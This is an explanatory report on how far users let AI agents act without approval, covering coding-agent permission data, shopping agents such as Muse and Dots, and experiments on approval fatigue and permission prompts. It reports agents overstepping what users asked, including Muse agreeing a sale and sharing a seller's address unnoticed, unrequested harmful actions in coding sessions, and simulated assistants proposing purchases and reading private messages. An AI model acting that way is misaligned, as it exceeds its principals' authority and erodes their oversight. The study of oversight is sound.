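Anthropic reported that by June 2026, before it changed Claude Code's default permissions, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written an allow-rule for shell commands. Shell commands are text instructions to the computer, and an allow-rule lets the agent run commands of a given kind without asking each time. The share of users with such a rule was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

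Many of these rules were very broad. According to Anthropic, 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is almost the same in practice. If these are shares of all active users, nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one; if they are shares of the people who wrote rules, about half did. The settings may therefore grant more than users intended. A developer tired of approving the same test script may not have realized that her new rule also lets the agent run a Python program that deletes her files.

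Anthropic also found that 62% of users had either run Claude Code with permission checks bypassed or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. This is weak evidence that users want autonomy, because it counts someone who clicked once for a harmless command the same as someone who never sees a prompt. A better measure is the share of interactive sessions that started with checks bypassed, which was 25%. That is between the February study's figures for newer and more experienced users, so it doesn't clearly show that full auto-approve had become more common. By then, some users had also opted into auto mode, which later became the default. Their sessions ran without routine approvals too, but wouldn't have counted as bypassed.

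*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) reports similar behavior at OpenAI, where a "sizable minority" of internal Codex users allowed every command beginning with "python". By default, Codex works freely inside a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer, and asks the user before going outside it. Auto-review mode sends those requests to a separate agent instead of the user.

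In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, 720 went outside the sandbox and would have needed a person's approval in the default mode. The reviewing agent approved 713 of them and refused seven, and Codex stopped to ask the user in only three cases. By April 2026, most Codex desktop use within OpenAI, measured by the amount of text the models processed, already ran with the reviewing agent. A few people with very long jobs could account for much of that use, so it doesn't show that most employees had chosen this mode.

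More information is available about the settings of GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant from Microsoft's GitHub, than about who uses them. In spring 2026, GitHub gave users three permission levels in Microsoft's code editor, called Default, Bypass Approvals and Autopilot (GitHub, 2026). On Autopilot, the agent approves its own actions, retries after errors and works until the task is complete. Techzine reports that Microsoft later enabled the Autopilot option for everyone but let users choose their default level, so Autopilot's availability is not evidence that people want it.

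A count of Copilot activity does suggest why they might. *87% Agent, 13% Human* (2026) summarizes a study by Microsoft and University of Illinois researchers that covered one week of use in June 2026, with 13.5 million sessions and 774.7 million tool calls. That is an average of 57 calls per session. If just a third of them required approval, a developer would face 19 prompts in an average session.

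### Why most developers say they rarely use autopilot

Developers' own accounts sound much more cautious. Stack Overflow, the programmers' question-and-answer site, surveyed 1,100 people in late April 2026. *Agents on a leash* (2026) reports that 63% of them rarely or never let agents run entirely on autopilot, and 60% block agents from making system changes without approval.

A few weeks later, the software companies Notion and Vercel and the investment firm Amplify Partners collected 1,053 responses from people who build with AI. In their report, *We surveyed over 1,000 engineers building with AI*, 10% of respondents using agents said their agents could only read data, 65% said their agents could also write data with a human in the loop, and 25% said their agents had full autonomy. Human approvals were the most common way of controlling agents, at 73%.

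Much of the contrast with Claude Code's records probably comes from how people interpret the word "autopilot". A developer who has switched off approval prompts but watches the screen, stops the agent when it goes wrong and reads the code afterward could truthfully say that she never lets it run entirely on autopilot. Anthropic would count the same session as full auto-approve. "Human in the loop" could likewise mean that a person approves every change or only that somebody looks at the finished work. The 60% who block unapproved system changes may still let an agent edit files freely.

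The surveys also count people, while much of Anthropic's data counts sessions. Suppose nine developers each run one session a day with approvals, and a tenth runs six without. Then 90% of the developers never use auto-approve, but 40% of the sessions do. Anthropic's figures by experience suggest that heavy users account for a disproportionate share of the auto-approved sessions.

The respondents differ as well. Of Stack Overflow's respondents, 41% didn't use agents at work. If the 63% includes them, it overstates how cautious agent users are. More respondents had recently used GitHub Copilot (61%) than Claude Code (51%), and Copilot's Autopilot mode was still in preview that April. The respondents were also probably not a random sample of developers. Our World in Data notes that people choose to take part in Stack Overflow's larger annual survey, which Stack Overflow promotes mainly through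 its own website, blog and email list.

The engineers' survey reached yet another group, with founders and chief technology officers making up 23% of respondents. Many were probably describing agents they build for customers or colleagues. They have good reason to be stricter with those than with a coding agent on their own laptop, where a mistake is easier to catch and undo. It is a coincidence that 25% of respondents reported full autonomy and 25% of Claude Code sessions started with checks bypassed, because the first figure measures how companies configure their agents and the second measures how individual sessions begin.

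Some developers may also make themselves sound more careful than they are, but the surveys and the records could differ this much even if everyone answered honestly, because many developers' answers depend on where the agent is running. Among Salerno and colleagues' respondents, 22% refused blanket permission and wanted the agent to ask each time, but 82% were more willing to grant permission when it worked in a controlled or isolated environment. About 31% were more careful at work than on personal projects, so the same developer may approve each command at work and turn the prompts off at home.

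## What happens when hands-off agents are offered to consumers?

Consumers have had few chances to try an agent that spends money without asking. OpenAI and Meta have both released shopping tools to a mass audience, but users must approve every purchase. Sales through these tools therefore can't show whether people would let an agent pay without approval, only whether they want help with the rest of their shopping. Results so far differ greatly. OpenAI scaled back its first attempt, Instant Checkout, after about five months of weak sales, while Meta reports a lot of shopping through Muse, the personal agent it launched in September 2026.

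### Instant Checkout

OpenAI launched Instant Checkout on September 29, 2025, letting people in the United States buy from American Etsy sellers without leaving ChatGPT. OpenAI said in *Buy it in ChatGPT* (2025) that over a million merchants using Shopify, which makes software for online stores, were "coming soon." More than 700 million people used ChatGPT each week. Merchants would pay a small fee on each sale, and shoppers would pay nothing extra.

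With Instant Checkout, a shopper could ask ChatGPT for running shoes under $100 and get a list in which some shoes had a Buy button. The shopper tapped the button and confirmed the order, address and payment details, and the merchant took the payment and shipped the shoes. OpenAI stressed that users would confirm each step. ChatGPT therefore had no authority to spend money, and the main change for shoppers was where they paid. Instant Checkout offered hardly any autonomy, so people who ignored the Buy button weren't rejecting autonomy.

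By March 2026, OpenAI had found that people researched products in ChatGPT but didn't buy them there, according to Search Engine Land's *OpenAI’s big ChatGPT Instant Checkout plan just changed*. OpenAI decided to focus on helping people find products and to let them pay in retailers' own apps, which connect to ChatGPT.

The most informative figure comes from Walmart, which began offering about 200,000 products through Instant Checkout in November 2025, according to Search Engine Land's *Walmart*. Daniel Danker, a Walmart executive vice president, told *WIRED* that the share of shoppers who bought was a third as high inside ChatGPT as when they clicked through to Walmart's website.

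Danker blamed the design of Instant Checkout, which could sell only one item at a time. PPC Land, a marketing news site, quotes Danker as saying customers feared "they're going to receive five boxes" instead of one. Walmart's customers often fill a basket over several days. The products that sold well fit this explanation fairly well. Vitamin and protein supplements were among the top sellers, and other successful products tended to cost enough to avoid the extra shipping fees on small orders.

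Walmart replaced Instant Checkout with its own chatbot, Sparky, which runs inside ChatGPT and shares a basket with Walmart's website and app. Danker gave the conversion figure while presenting this replacement, and Walmart has a commercial reason to keep customers in a setting it controls, because it also sells advertising there. But Walmart had little reason to make ChatGPT look bad, since Danker said ChatGPT was bringing in new customers at about twice the rate of search engines.

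### Reluctant shoppers or empty shelves?

Two common explanations for the weak sales are that people prefer to pay where they have paid before, such as on Amazon or with Apple Pay, and that there wasn't much to buy. OpenAI had promised more than a million Shopify merchants, but in March 2026 Shopify's president, Harley Finkelstein, said that only about a dozen were using AI tools, although Shopify supported ChatGPT and two rival assistants.

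Adding merchants was hard work. Landymore points out in *OpenAI's Pivot Into Shopping Has Been a Disaster* that a store inside a chatbot needs live prices for millions of products and someone to handle refunds, cancellations, fraud and sales tax. A slightly outdated price can make a payment fail.

We can't separate the two explanations by counting purchases. Suppose 10,000 people ask ChatGPT what to buy and ten of them buy in the chat. If ChatGPT showed all 10,000 a Buy button, only one in a thousand used it, so shoppers were reluctant. If it showed the button to only 100 people, one in ten used it, so shoppers were fairly keen. Each problem also makes the other worse, because merchants don't hurry to join a store without customers, and the resulting lack of products keeps customers from returning.

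Walmart's figure is better evidence because Walmart had put many products up for sale, so a shortage of products can't easily explain why people who saw them bought them less often in the chat. Still, the comparison wasn't an experiment. The products for sale in the chat may have differed from those that required a click, and people who click through to a store may already be more interested in buying. Even if buying in the chat caused the whole gap, the reason could be the single-item baskets rather than distrust of ChatGPT.

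A retailer could settle this by showing the same product to similar shoppers and randomly giving half of them a Buy button and the other half a link to its site, with the same basket in both places. That test would compare only two places to pay. To learn about autonomy, the retailer would need a third group whose agent could pay by itself up to a limit.

In late March, Shopify announced that millions of merchants could sell through AI chats while keeping checkout on their own sites, according to Axios' *Retailers split on AI checkout options amid mixed results*. If sales then rose, that wouldn't show whether shoppers were responding to the familiar checkout or to the larger choice of merchants, because both arrived together.

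Selling inside another company's app seems to be difficult even when no AI is involved. Meta phased out checkout inside Facebook and Instagram by August 2025 and sent shoppers back to merchants' websites, saying this gave businesses more control. PPC Land compares the move with OpenAI's retreat.

Some companies still think selling through AI assistants can work. Gap chose to sell directly inside Google's Gemini assistant the same month Walmart published its disappointing figure. OpenAI tried again on December 2, 2026, when it gave American subscribers to its $20-a-month plan access to Wallet, a feature for completing purchases within ChatGPT (Ortiz, 2026, *Dots opens up*). Wallet also requires the user's approval.

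### What shoppers tell pollsters

Polls from 2026 suggest that people are happier to let an agent look for products than to let it pay. In a May survey by PYMNTS, a trade publisher that covers the payments business, consumers readily accepted AI for finding and comparing products but wanted more human oversight of payments and of decisions they couldn't reverse (*Consumers Want AI to Shop With Them, Not for Them*, 2026). Sandle's *Consumers want AI to help them shop* (2026) describes European research in which most people weren't ready to give an agent control of their money.

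In Accenture's international survey, too, far more people would hand over purchase decisions than were open to fully autonomous shopping. But these answers combine choosing with paying, which people may feel differently about. Someone might let an agent pick a brand of detergent but want to approve the payment. She might also choose a coat herself and let the agent buy it without asking when the price drops below $80, in which case she has still made nearly all of the decisions.

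Both organizations have a commercial interest here. PYMNTS sells advertising and partnerships, and Accenture advises companies on using AI. Both benefit if companies believe that shoppers will accept agents only when businesses handle them skillfully, though neither gains from making shoppers sound hostile to AI. PYMNTS concludes roughly this, arguing that adoption will depend less on better technology than on how well businesses balance automation with human control. Their commercial interest is a reason to be careful with the advice, but probably not to dismiss the basic pattern, because Britain's financial regulator, which doesn't sell shopping agents, also found that willingness fell as an AI service gained more authority.

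The polls may also go out of date quickly. Webster (2026) reports in *Who Really Wants an AI Personal Assistant?*, using more recent PYMNTS data, that experience with AI helps predict who is ready to hand over control first. Many people who answered the May survey could not have tried Muse or OpenAI's rival agent, Dots, because neither was on the market yet.

### Muse

Meta's personal agent, Muse, can do much more than a Buy button. It can send email, book travel, fill out forms, try to lower bills and buy things. According to TechRepublic's *Meta Launches Muse AI Agent to Run Errands, Book Travel, and Shop*, it keeps working after the user closes the app and can use what it remembers from earlier conversations to make unprompted suggestions.

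Muse asks before sensitive actions such as sending an email or making a purchase. According to Tom's Guide's *Meta just launched an AI that can actually run your life online*, users also choose its permissions for each service. For example, someone can let Muse read her email but not send any. PPC Land reports that a second program, Sentinel, checks Muse's actions before they reach the internet and asks the user for permission if necessary.

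The rule for purchases is stricter. When Meta brought Muse to Britain in November 2026, it said that shoppers must approve each purchase individually, even if they have linked a store or saved their card details, according to GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026). Muse can search for a gift and compare options after a shopper closes the app, but it needs her approval to buy one.

Setting up Muse, connecting an account and letting it act are therefore separate decisions. Someone who had Muse on her phone for months without connecting her bank or any store would count as having set up an agent, as would someone who connected everything on the first day and then refused every purchase.

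Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, gave the fullest figures on an earnings call (Meta, *Third Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call*, 2026). Earlier figures appear in Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta’s Muse app surpasses 5M downloads and 3M weekly users*, and in The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*, which draws on Meta's internal data.

| What people did | How many | Source |
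|---|---|---|
| Downloaded the app | Over 5 million by October 1, 2026 | Hutchinson |
| Used Muse in some way during a week | Over 4 million, a few weeks after launch | The Information |
| Gave Muse at least one prompt during a week | Over 3 million, at about the same time | The Information |
| Set up an agent | Over 10 million in the US and Canada by October 21 | Meta |
| Used Muse on a given day | About 25% of those who had set it up | Meta |
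| Used Muse for shopping | Over a quarter of people using it | Meta |

The daily figure works out to about 2.5 million people. Zuckerberg said this rate was more than twice the early rate of Threads, Meta's social network for short posts. That is impressive for a new product, but Muse had been out for only a month and a half, so it was too early to know how many people would still use it after six months.

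Zuckerberg also said that retention seemed to improve the longer the earliest adopters used Muse. This may be partly because Muse becomes more useful as it learns about someone, but the same thing happens with most apps because people who dislike an app tend to leave early. To distinguish the two explanations, Meta would have to publish the share of each week's new users who were still active one, two and three months later.

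The difference between The Information's two weekly figures is roughly a million people, who used Muse without giving it a prompt. They may have been reading its suggestions or checking on tasks they had started earlier. Counting prompts could understate how much people rely on an agent that works unprompted.

Shopping was the most common use, and the average purchase was over $200. In the first week, Meta had to work with the payment company Stripe to raise credit limits because people were spending more than expected. These figures suggest that some consumers will shop through an agent, but they don't show how many purchases people made or how often they rejected what Muse proposed. "Shopping" may also include people who only compared prices, and a few expensive orders could have raised the average. Meta also has an incentive to present Muse as a success, because it plans to charge businesses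 a fee when Muse helps them make a sale (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*).

The approval step probably doesn't explain why Instant Checkout struggled while Muse appears to be doing well, because both made the user approve each purchase. A more likely reason is that Muse does more of the work before the payment. It can keep searching for hours and remember what the user wanted last week. It also launched a year later, with better models. It's unclear how much better Muse has done, because Meta hasn't released a conversion rate to compare with Walmart's.

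Users who let an agent use their account may not expect everything it does there, as one early incident shows. Matt Robb used Muse to handle something he was selling on Facebook Marketplace. Muse negotiated with a buyer, agreed on a price, shared Robb's address and arranged a pickup, but Robb didn't realize that somebody was coming, according to Sood (2026), in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*. Meta was investigating, and it was unclear whether Muse had exceeded its permissions or Robb had granted them without expecting this result. One case can't show how often this happens. But requiring approval for every purchase wouldn't have helped Robb, because he was selling.

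### Dots and OpenClaw

OpenAI launched Dots, personal agents within ChatGPT, in September 2026 for subscribers paying $100 a month. On December 2, it opened them to subscribers paying $20, as Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*. OpenAI's *Introducing dots* calls them "always-on agents." They can browse the web, send email and make purchases, depending on which accounts the user connects.

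OpenAI's examples suggest where it limits an agent's autonomy. In OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a Dot notices that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less. It checks the store's price-match policy without being asked, but starts a refund request only after the user approves. In another example, it notices an unexpected increase in an internet bill and looks for a better deal. This is bounded autonomy again, although the agent now also chooses what to work on.

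Users can monitor, stop or redirect a Dot's background tasks. Setting up a Dot takes very little commitment. Ortiz, a reporter who had been skeptical of such agents, tapped the Dots tab at random and set one up, and the observations it soon sent changed Ortiz's mind. Someone could enjoy notifications like these for months without letting the agent send an email.

Neither Forlini nor Ortiz gives figures for how many people use Dots, how many keep using them or how often users approve what a Dot proposes. OpenAI told reporters that it had worked with its $100 subscribers to improve the product, but it describes them as power users, and other people may not share their enthusiasm. Low numbers from the first two months wouldn't prove a lack of interest either, since OpenAI restricted access, partly because Dots need a lot of computing power.

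Future counts will have the opposite problem. OpenAI is enabling Dots by default for companies on its Enterprise plan, so a count of enabled accounts will include employees who never asked for one. A more useful measure would be the number of people who connect an account and then approve an action or, better still, the number who choose to remove an approval step.

OpenClaw gives its users more freedom than either of these products. It is free, open-source software that people run on their own computers and talk to through messaging apps such as WhatsApp. It can run commands, work with files, use a web browser, and start on a schedule to check whether anything needs doing. Its owner's setup largely determines what it must confirm, and no company requires approval for each purchase.

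That freedom makes OpenClaw a more direct test of whether people want an agent to act alone, but its popularity is harder to measure. People run their own copies, so no company can count active users as Meta can. Downloads show that people are interested in OpenClaw, as do the stars programmers give it on the code-sharing site GitHub, but neither shows whether people still use it a month later or have let it spend money. Its users are also probably more technical than most shoppers, and more willing to tolerate an agent that sometimes goes wrong.

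## Does approving an agent's request show that the user wants it to proceed?

An approval shows that someone allowed an action, but it is weaker evidence of what they want than it looks. Users of coding agents approve nearly every request, and in experiments people have also approved dangerous commands and unrequested purchases. This matters for shopping agents too, because Meta and OpenAI both require approval for purchases and will soon have long records of customer approvals.

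### How approving becomes a habit

A developer might ask a coding agent to fix a broken login page. In Claude Code's manual mode, the agent asks permission before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network, according to Anthropic's documentation page *Choose a permission mode*. It would ask to edit a file, run a test, edit the file again and rerun the test, so fixing the page could easily take twenty permission prompts.

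Nearly all of the agent's approval requests are harmless. The user reads the first few carefully and finds nothing wrong. Each request interrupts what she is doing, and the agent sits idle until she answers. Reading one takes perhaps ten seconds and almost never changes her answer, so it soon feels like a waste of time. By the end of the afternoon she clicks "approve" as soon as the box appears, and she may approve a request to delete her customer database the same way.

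Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) describes approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. One developer told Salerno and colleagues that prompts defeat the point of working faster "because every 10 seconds I have to click something."

The same thing happens with ordinary computer warnings. *Harnessing the Challenges and Solutions to Improve Security Warnings*, a review of earlier research, describes a study in which the time people spent on a repeated message fell from about 15 seconds to 2 after three exposures. Kirwan, Bjornn and colleagues (2020) explain in *Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects* that the brain's response to a repeated warning also weakens. People may therefore stop reading prompts without deciding to.

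Dangerous requests are also rare, which makes them harder to spot. People miss what they're searching for far more often when it seldom appears, and this happens even to trained radiologists and airport screeners (*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* summarizes the evidence). In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared either 10% or 50% of the time, and attributed most of the misses to wandering attention. Looking for a shape on a screen is only loosely comparable to judging a command, but dangerous commands are probably much rarer than one request in ten.

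Many developers notice some of this in themselves. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 47.7% of respondents said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. The last figure is probably too low, since people who no longer notice the prompts may not realize they have become less careful. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) hypothesizes that developers review requests less carefully as they pile up within a session, and that developers who watch an agent's output closely review its requests less closely.

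Other people turn off the prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 incident reports and found that in 80 of them the user had let the agent act without asking for approval. Some users accept that risk because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds of prompts per session. Approval fatigue may therefore explain part of the rise in auto-approve among experienced Claude Code users. A developer might switch off two hundred bad questions a day but gladly answer five good ones, and a company would be wrong to conclude that she wanted no questions at all.

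A user may approve an agent's request because she has no better option. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviewed five commercial agents and found that users' only alternative to approving actions themselves was often an automated reviewer they had little or no control over.

### Why people approve commands but send back plans

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval. Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many users click through permission prompts reflexively.

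The 97% approval rate doesn't by itself show that users want the requests they approve to proceed. Suppose that 1,000 requests include five that the user wouldn't want. Someone who reads every request and never makes a mistake will approve 99.5% of them, only half a percentage point less than someone who approves them all without reading. Still, users must be reading at least some of the requests, because a 3% rejection rate at twenty prompts a session means a refusal roughly every other session.

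Hospitals have had a similar problem for longer. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* reports that clinicians can override more than 90% of medication alerts. It warns that false alarms can make overriding a habit and cause clinicians to miss the true ones. But *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* cautions that overriding an alert is not the same as fatigue or inattention. For example, a doctor may override an alert because they know the patient has taken the drug safely for years.

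Changes in the approval rate over time are also hard to interpret. Anthropic reported a rate of 93% in March. By August, users might have become less attentive, or newer models might have made fewer bad requests. The most impatient users could also have turned off approval prompts, which would remove them from the figures.

The 39% rejection rate for plans may overstate how often users refused a plan outright. In spring 2026, *Choose a permission mode* listed three ways to approve a plan and one way to decline it, "Keep planning," which sends the user's comments back to Claude for another round of planning. If Anthropic counts these responses as rejections, many of the rejections were probably requests for changes. For example, someone who likes most of a plan but wants to keep the old database would choose "Keep planning."

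Plans are also easier to judge. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) compared the ways agents ask for approval and found that plans and previews of edits give the user the most information. Prompts for single commands, the most common kind, give the least, often only the raw command on one line. Users see a plan before the work begins, and it describes something they have opinions about, such as whether customers should log in with a password or an emailed link.

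Some of the gap must come from differences between the requests themselves. Users have little reason to object to a command that lists the files in a folder, but they could suggest changes to almost any plan for a new login page. People who ask for plans may also be more careful, or have harder tasks. So the comparison doesn't prove that users read plans and ignore commands, though it fits the earlier finding that Claude Code users make most of the decisions about what to build and leave most decisions about how to build it to the agent. A company would learn more about what its users prefer from their comments on plans than from whether they approve commands.

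### What 1,053 testers let through

To find out whether people read permission prompts, researchers have to show them a request they clearly ought to refuse. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers hired through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behavior was under study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which never ran.

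Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused a dangerous command. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The automated check that Anthropic built to replace permission prompts blocked 89% of the same commands.

Fatigue within the session could explain why the share of testers who didn't approve the dangerous command fell from 17% to 5%, but not why about five in six approved it near the start, before fifty prompts could have worn them down. They may have brought the habit from their ordinary work, misunderstood the command, or assumed that nothing in a test could do any harm.

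Even that drop might not be entirely due to fatigue. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the timing of the dangerous prompt at random. If the testers who got through 50 prompts were mostly those who clicked fastest, they might have missed the dangerous command whenever it appeared.

The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had much less reason to read than a developer who could lose a month of her own work. But the study may also have made them more careful than usual, because people who know they are being evaluated usually try harder. The missing stakes probably matter more, so 13.6% is likely to be too low for developers working on something they care about.

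Anthropic has some indirect evidence from real projects. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged for review, and had a model grade how much harm they contained. A seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. So harmful actions do get past people working on their own projects. But users chose which mode to work in, and some of the actions may have run under allow-rules without a prompt, so we can't tell from these figures how often someone read a dangerous request and approved it.

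Paid testers may also have hurried, because they mainly wanted to finish. This objection is weaker, since ordinary developers hurry too. One person Salerno and colleagues interviewed often approves requests without much thought when rushing to deliver something.

Anthropic's commercial interest is harder to dismiss. It published the experiment in the announcement that made its automated check the default, and a finding that people review prompts well would have undermined that decision. Simon Willison (2026), an independent developer, agreed on his weblog that confirmation fatigue is real and that asking users to click "OK" every few steps won't keep them safe, but he wanted more independent confirmation of the company's security claims. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to the systems their customers depend on, so it sees some value in human review.

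In an independent study, people judged requests better but still approved many that they should have denied. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny an agent's requests in email, document and purchasing tasks. Each made 12 decisions, and half of the requests broke a restriction the user had set. For example, an agent told to send an auditor only summary totals might ask to send a file containing the raw invoices.

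The volunteers saw one of four kinds of prompt, with 20 people in each group.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Also the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
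| The same facts, organized around what the action would lead to | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

These people were plainly thinking about their answers, since even with the shortest prompt they approved far more harmless requests than unsafe ones. They also had only 12 decisions to make, so they had little time to grow tired. Yet they approved more than half of the unsafe requests when the prompt left out what they needed to know. Better information cut that share by more than half, although the difference between the last two prompts could be due to chance. Fatigue is therefore only one reason people approve things they wouldn't want. A fresh, attentive user can make the same mistake if the prompt refers to a file without describing what is in it.

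Real users would probably do worse than these volunteers at spotting unsafe requests, because a smaller share of the requests they see will be unsafe. Half of the volunteers' requests were unsafe, so they had good reason to be suspicious after the first few.

Users' confidence doesn't show whether they checked properly either. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced code with a hidden defect. Participants often missed the defect while remaining highly confident, but readily noticed a problem when the code visibly failed. The researchers had earlier interviewed 12 regular AI users, some of whom said they kept prompting and approving without thinking much about what the agent was doing, though a log of their sessions would make them look closely involved.

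### People who ask to be asked, then say yes

This might suggest that users should decide in advance, when they aren't in the middle of something else. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested the idea in August 2026 with 113 Americans who didn't work in the software industry. They supervised an imaginary assistant that proposed 18 actions over a day of email, travel and errands. Eleven were necessary to do what the user had asked, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass that nobody had requested.

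Yan compared three ways of granting permission.

- One group of 34 people had to allow or deny every action.
- For a group of 44, an AI model let eight of the necessary actions go ahead and asked the participant about the other ten, which included all seven cases of overreach.
- A group of 35 first set four standing rules. For spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information, they chose whether the assistant should go ahead, ask first or never do it. Five actions that fell outside these categories ran automatically.

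The people with standing rules blocked the least overreach, about 40%, compared with 54% for the group with the AI model and 60% for the people who decided on every action. After adjustment, the gap between the standing-rules group and the people who decided on every action was 20 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8 to 32). The gap with the AI-model group was smaller and wasn't statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

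Standing rules failed to help mainly because most of them only required the assistant to ask first. Of the 140 rules the 35 participants set, 114 were "ask," 16 were "never," and 10 were "go ahead." When the assistant asked, people mostly agreed. Of the 148 overreach actions that ran in this group, participants had approved 133, and the other 15 ran automatically under a "go ahead" rule.

Approval rates differed a good deal between actions. The last column excludes participants whose rules had already allowed or blocked the action, because they never saw the request.

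| Overreach action | Approved by people who decided on everything | Approved by people with the AI model | Approved by people whose rule was "ask" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
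| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Post publicly that the user is traveling | 21% | 30% | 48% |

Approval fatigue is a poor explanation for these results. People with standing rules saw about 11 prompts on average and approved the most overreach, while those who decided on everything saw 18 and approved the least. The first group also spent about nine seconds on each decision, long enough to read a one-line description such as "Buy a $25 airport lounge pass."

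The last column is partly misleading because it leaves out people who had chosen "never", who would presumably have refused more often. But this can't explain the whole difference. Across all participants and all overreach actions, with or without a prompt, 60% of the actions ran in the group with standing rules, compared with 40% in the group that decided on everything. Yan couldn't determine why. Perhaps setting rules made people feel protected, so they looked less critically at the requests that still reached them.

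Yan describes the result as a gap between preference and commitment. "Ask me first" expresses a preference about who decides, but it doesn't commit the user to any answer. A participant who chose it for spending money hadn't ruled out the ride or the lounge pass, so she didn't break her own rule when she approved the pass that evening.

Even when participants seemed to know what they wanted, they often didn't set a rule to match. Before the simulated day, everyone answered two questions about each category, such as whether the assistant should read their private messages to fill in some details. In the group with standing rules, there were 22 cases where a participant answered "go ahead" to both questions or "never" to both, but the participant set the matching rule in only 11 of them. Later, participants with an "ask" rule were asked to approve 56 overreach actions of a kind they had earlier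 said the assistant should never do, and they approved 24.

Some of this caution was sensible. A "never" rule for spending would have blocked the airport ride as well as the lounge pass, and the "never" rules that people did set blocked 11 necessary actions. Narrower categories might have produced firmer rules. Even so, 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask" for private information, where everything the assistant later attempted was overreach, though they couldn't have known that in advance.

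Users may also have wanted some of the overreach they approved. Yan counted an action as overreach if the task didn't call for it, but a traveler may be glad to have an agent confirm her flight. Nearly everyone allowed that call under all three designs, so it looks more like a welcome extra than a lapse. It's harder to believe that participants wanted the agent to read private messages. And since the money, messages and bank records weren't real, participants had less reason to refuse than they would with their own.

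Participants with an "ask" rule approved two-thirds of the overreach they saw and refused the other third. An agent that treated their usual approval as permission would have taken 66 actions that they turned down. A company could therefore overestimate how much control customers want if it looked only at the "ask" rules, or underestimate it if it looked only at the approvals. Many people who say in surveys that they want an agent to ask before it acts probably mean it, but that answer doesn't show whether they would approve its requests.

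### What an approval log can support

A refusal is much better evidence of what a user wants than an approval. With the shortest prompt in Hossain and colleagues' study, people were only 1.7 times as likely to approve a harmless request as an unsafe one, but more than five times as likely to refuse an unsafe request as a harmless one. Refusing takes a decision, whereas people may approve a request only because that is the quickest way to get back to work.

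Suppose the lamp seller's agent asks her about 300 refunds in a month, and she approves 291 of them. If most of the nine refusals concern parcels that buyers said never arrived, the agent should keep asking about lost parcels. She might also have approved all 180 refunds under $50 for broken lamps. Removing those prompts would save her time and change very little, because the money went out whether or not she read them. That is a good argument for dropping a prompt when the amounts are small and mistakes are easy to correct, and it holds even if we don't know what she wants.

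The log can't justify giving the agent authority over anything it hasn't yet asked about, or show that she wanted every refund she approved. Some of the 291 may have gone to customers who just disliked the color. If she was clicking quickly, the agent's overreach would look like her preference, and a system that learned from her clicks would then pay such refunds automatically. Salerno and colleagues warn against this kind of inference because repeated approval may reflect fatigue or a deadline rather than a stable preference.

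Before extending the agent's authority, its maker could show her a few of the approved refunds again when she isn't busy and ask whether she would have paid them. A narrow rule that she wrote without being asked, such as letting the agent refund broken lamps up to $50, would be even stronger evidence. But few people may write such rules unprompted. Even when Yan required participants to set rules, only 10 of the 140 allowed the assistant to go ahead.

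## When do people keep control even though automation would do better?

Checking an agent's work makes financial sense when the mistakes it prevents would cost more than the checking. Let p be the chance that an action is wrong, L the loss if it goes ahead, d the chance that the person catches the mistake, and c the cost of checking. A check pays if

p × L × d > c

Suppose the lamp seller's agent asks her to approve each $50 refund, and one in a hundred is a mistake that would lose her the full $50. Reading a request takes ten seconds, which costs about $0.17 if her time is worth $60 an hour. If she catches 90% of mistakes, each check saves $0.45 on average (0.01 × $50 × 0.9), so she should keep checking. If she catches only 13.6%, the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's paid testers refused, each check saves about $0.07, and she would do better to let the agent issue refunds without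 asking.

She breaks even if she catches 34% of mistakes. If she checks carelessly and catches only 13.6%, checking is still worthwhile for refunds above $125.

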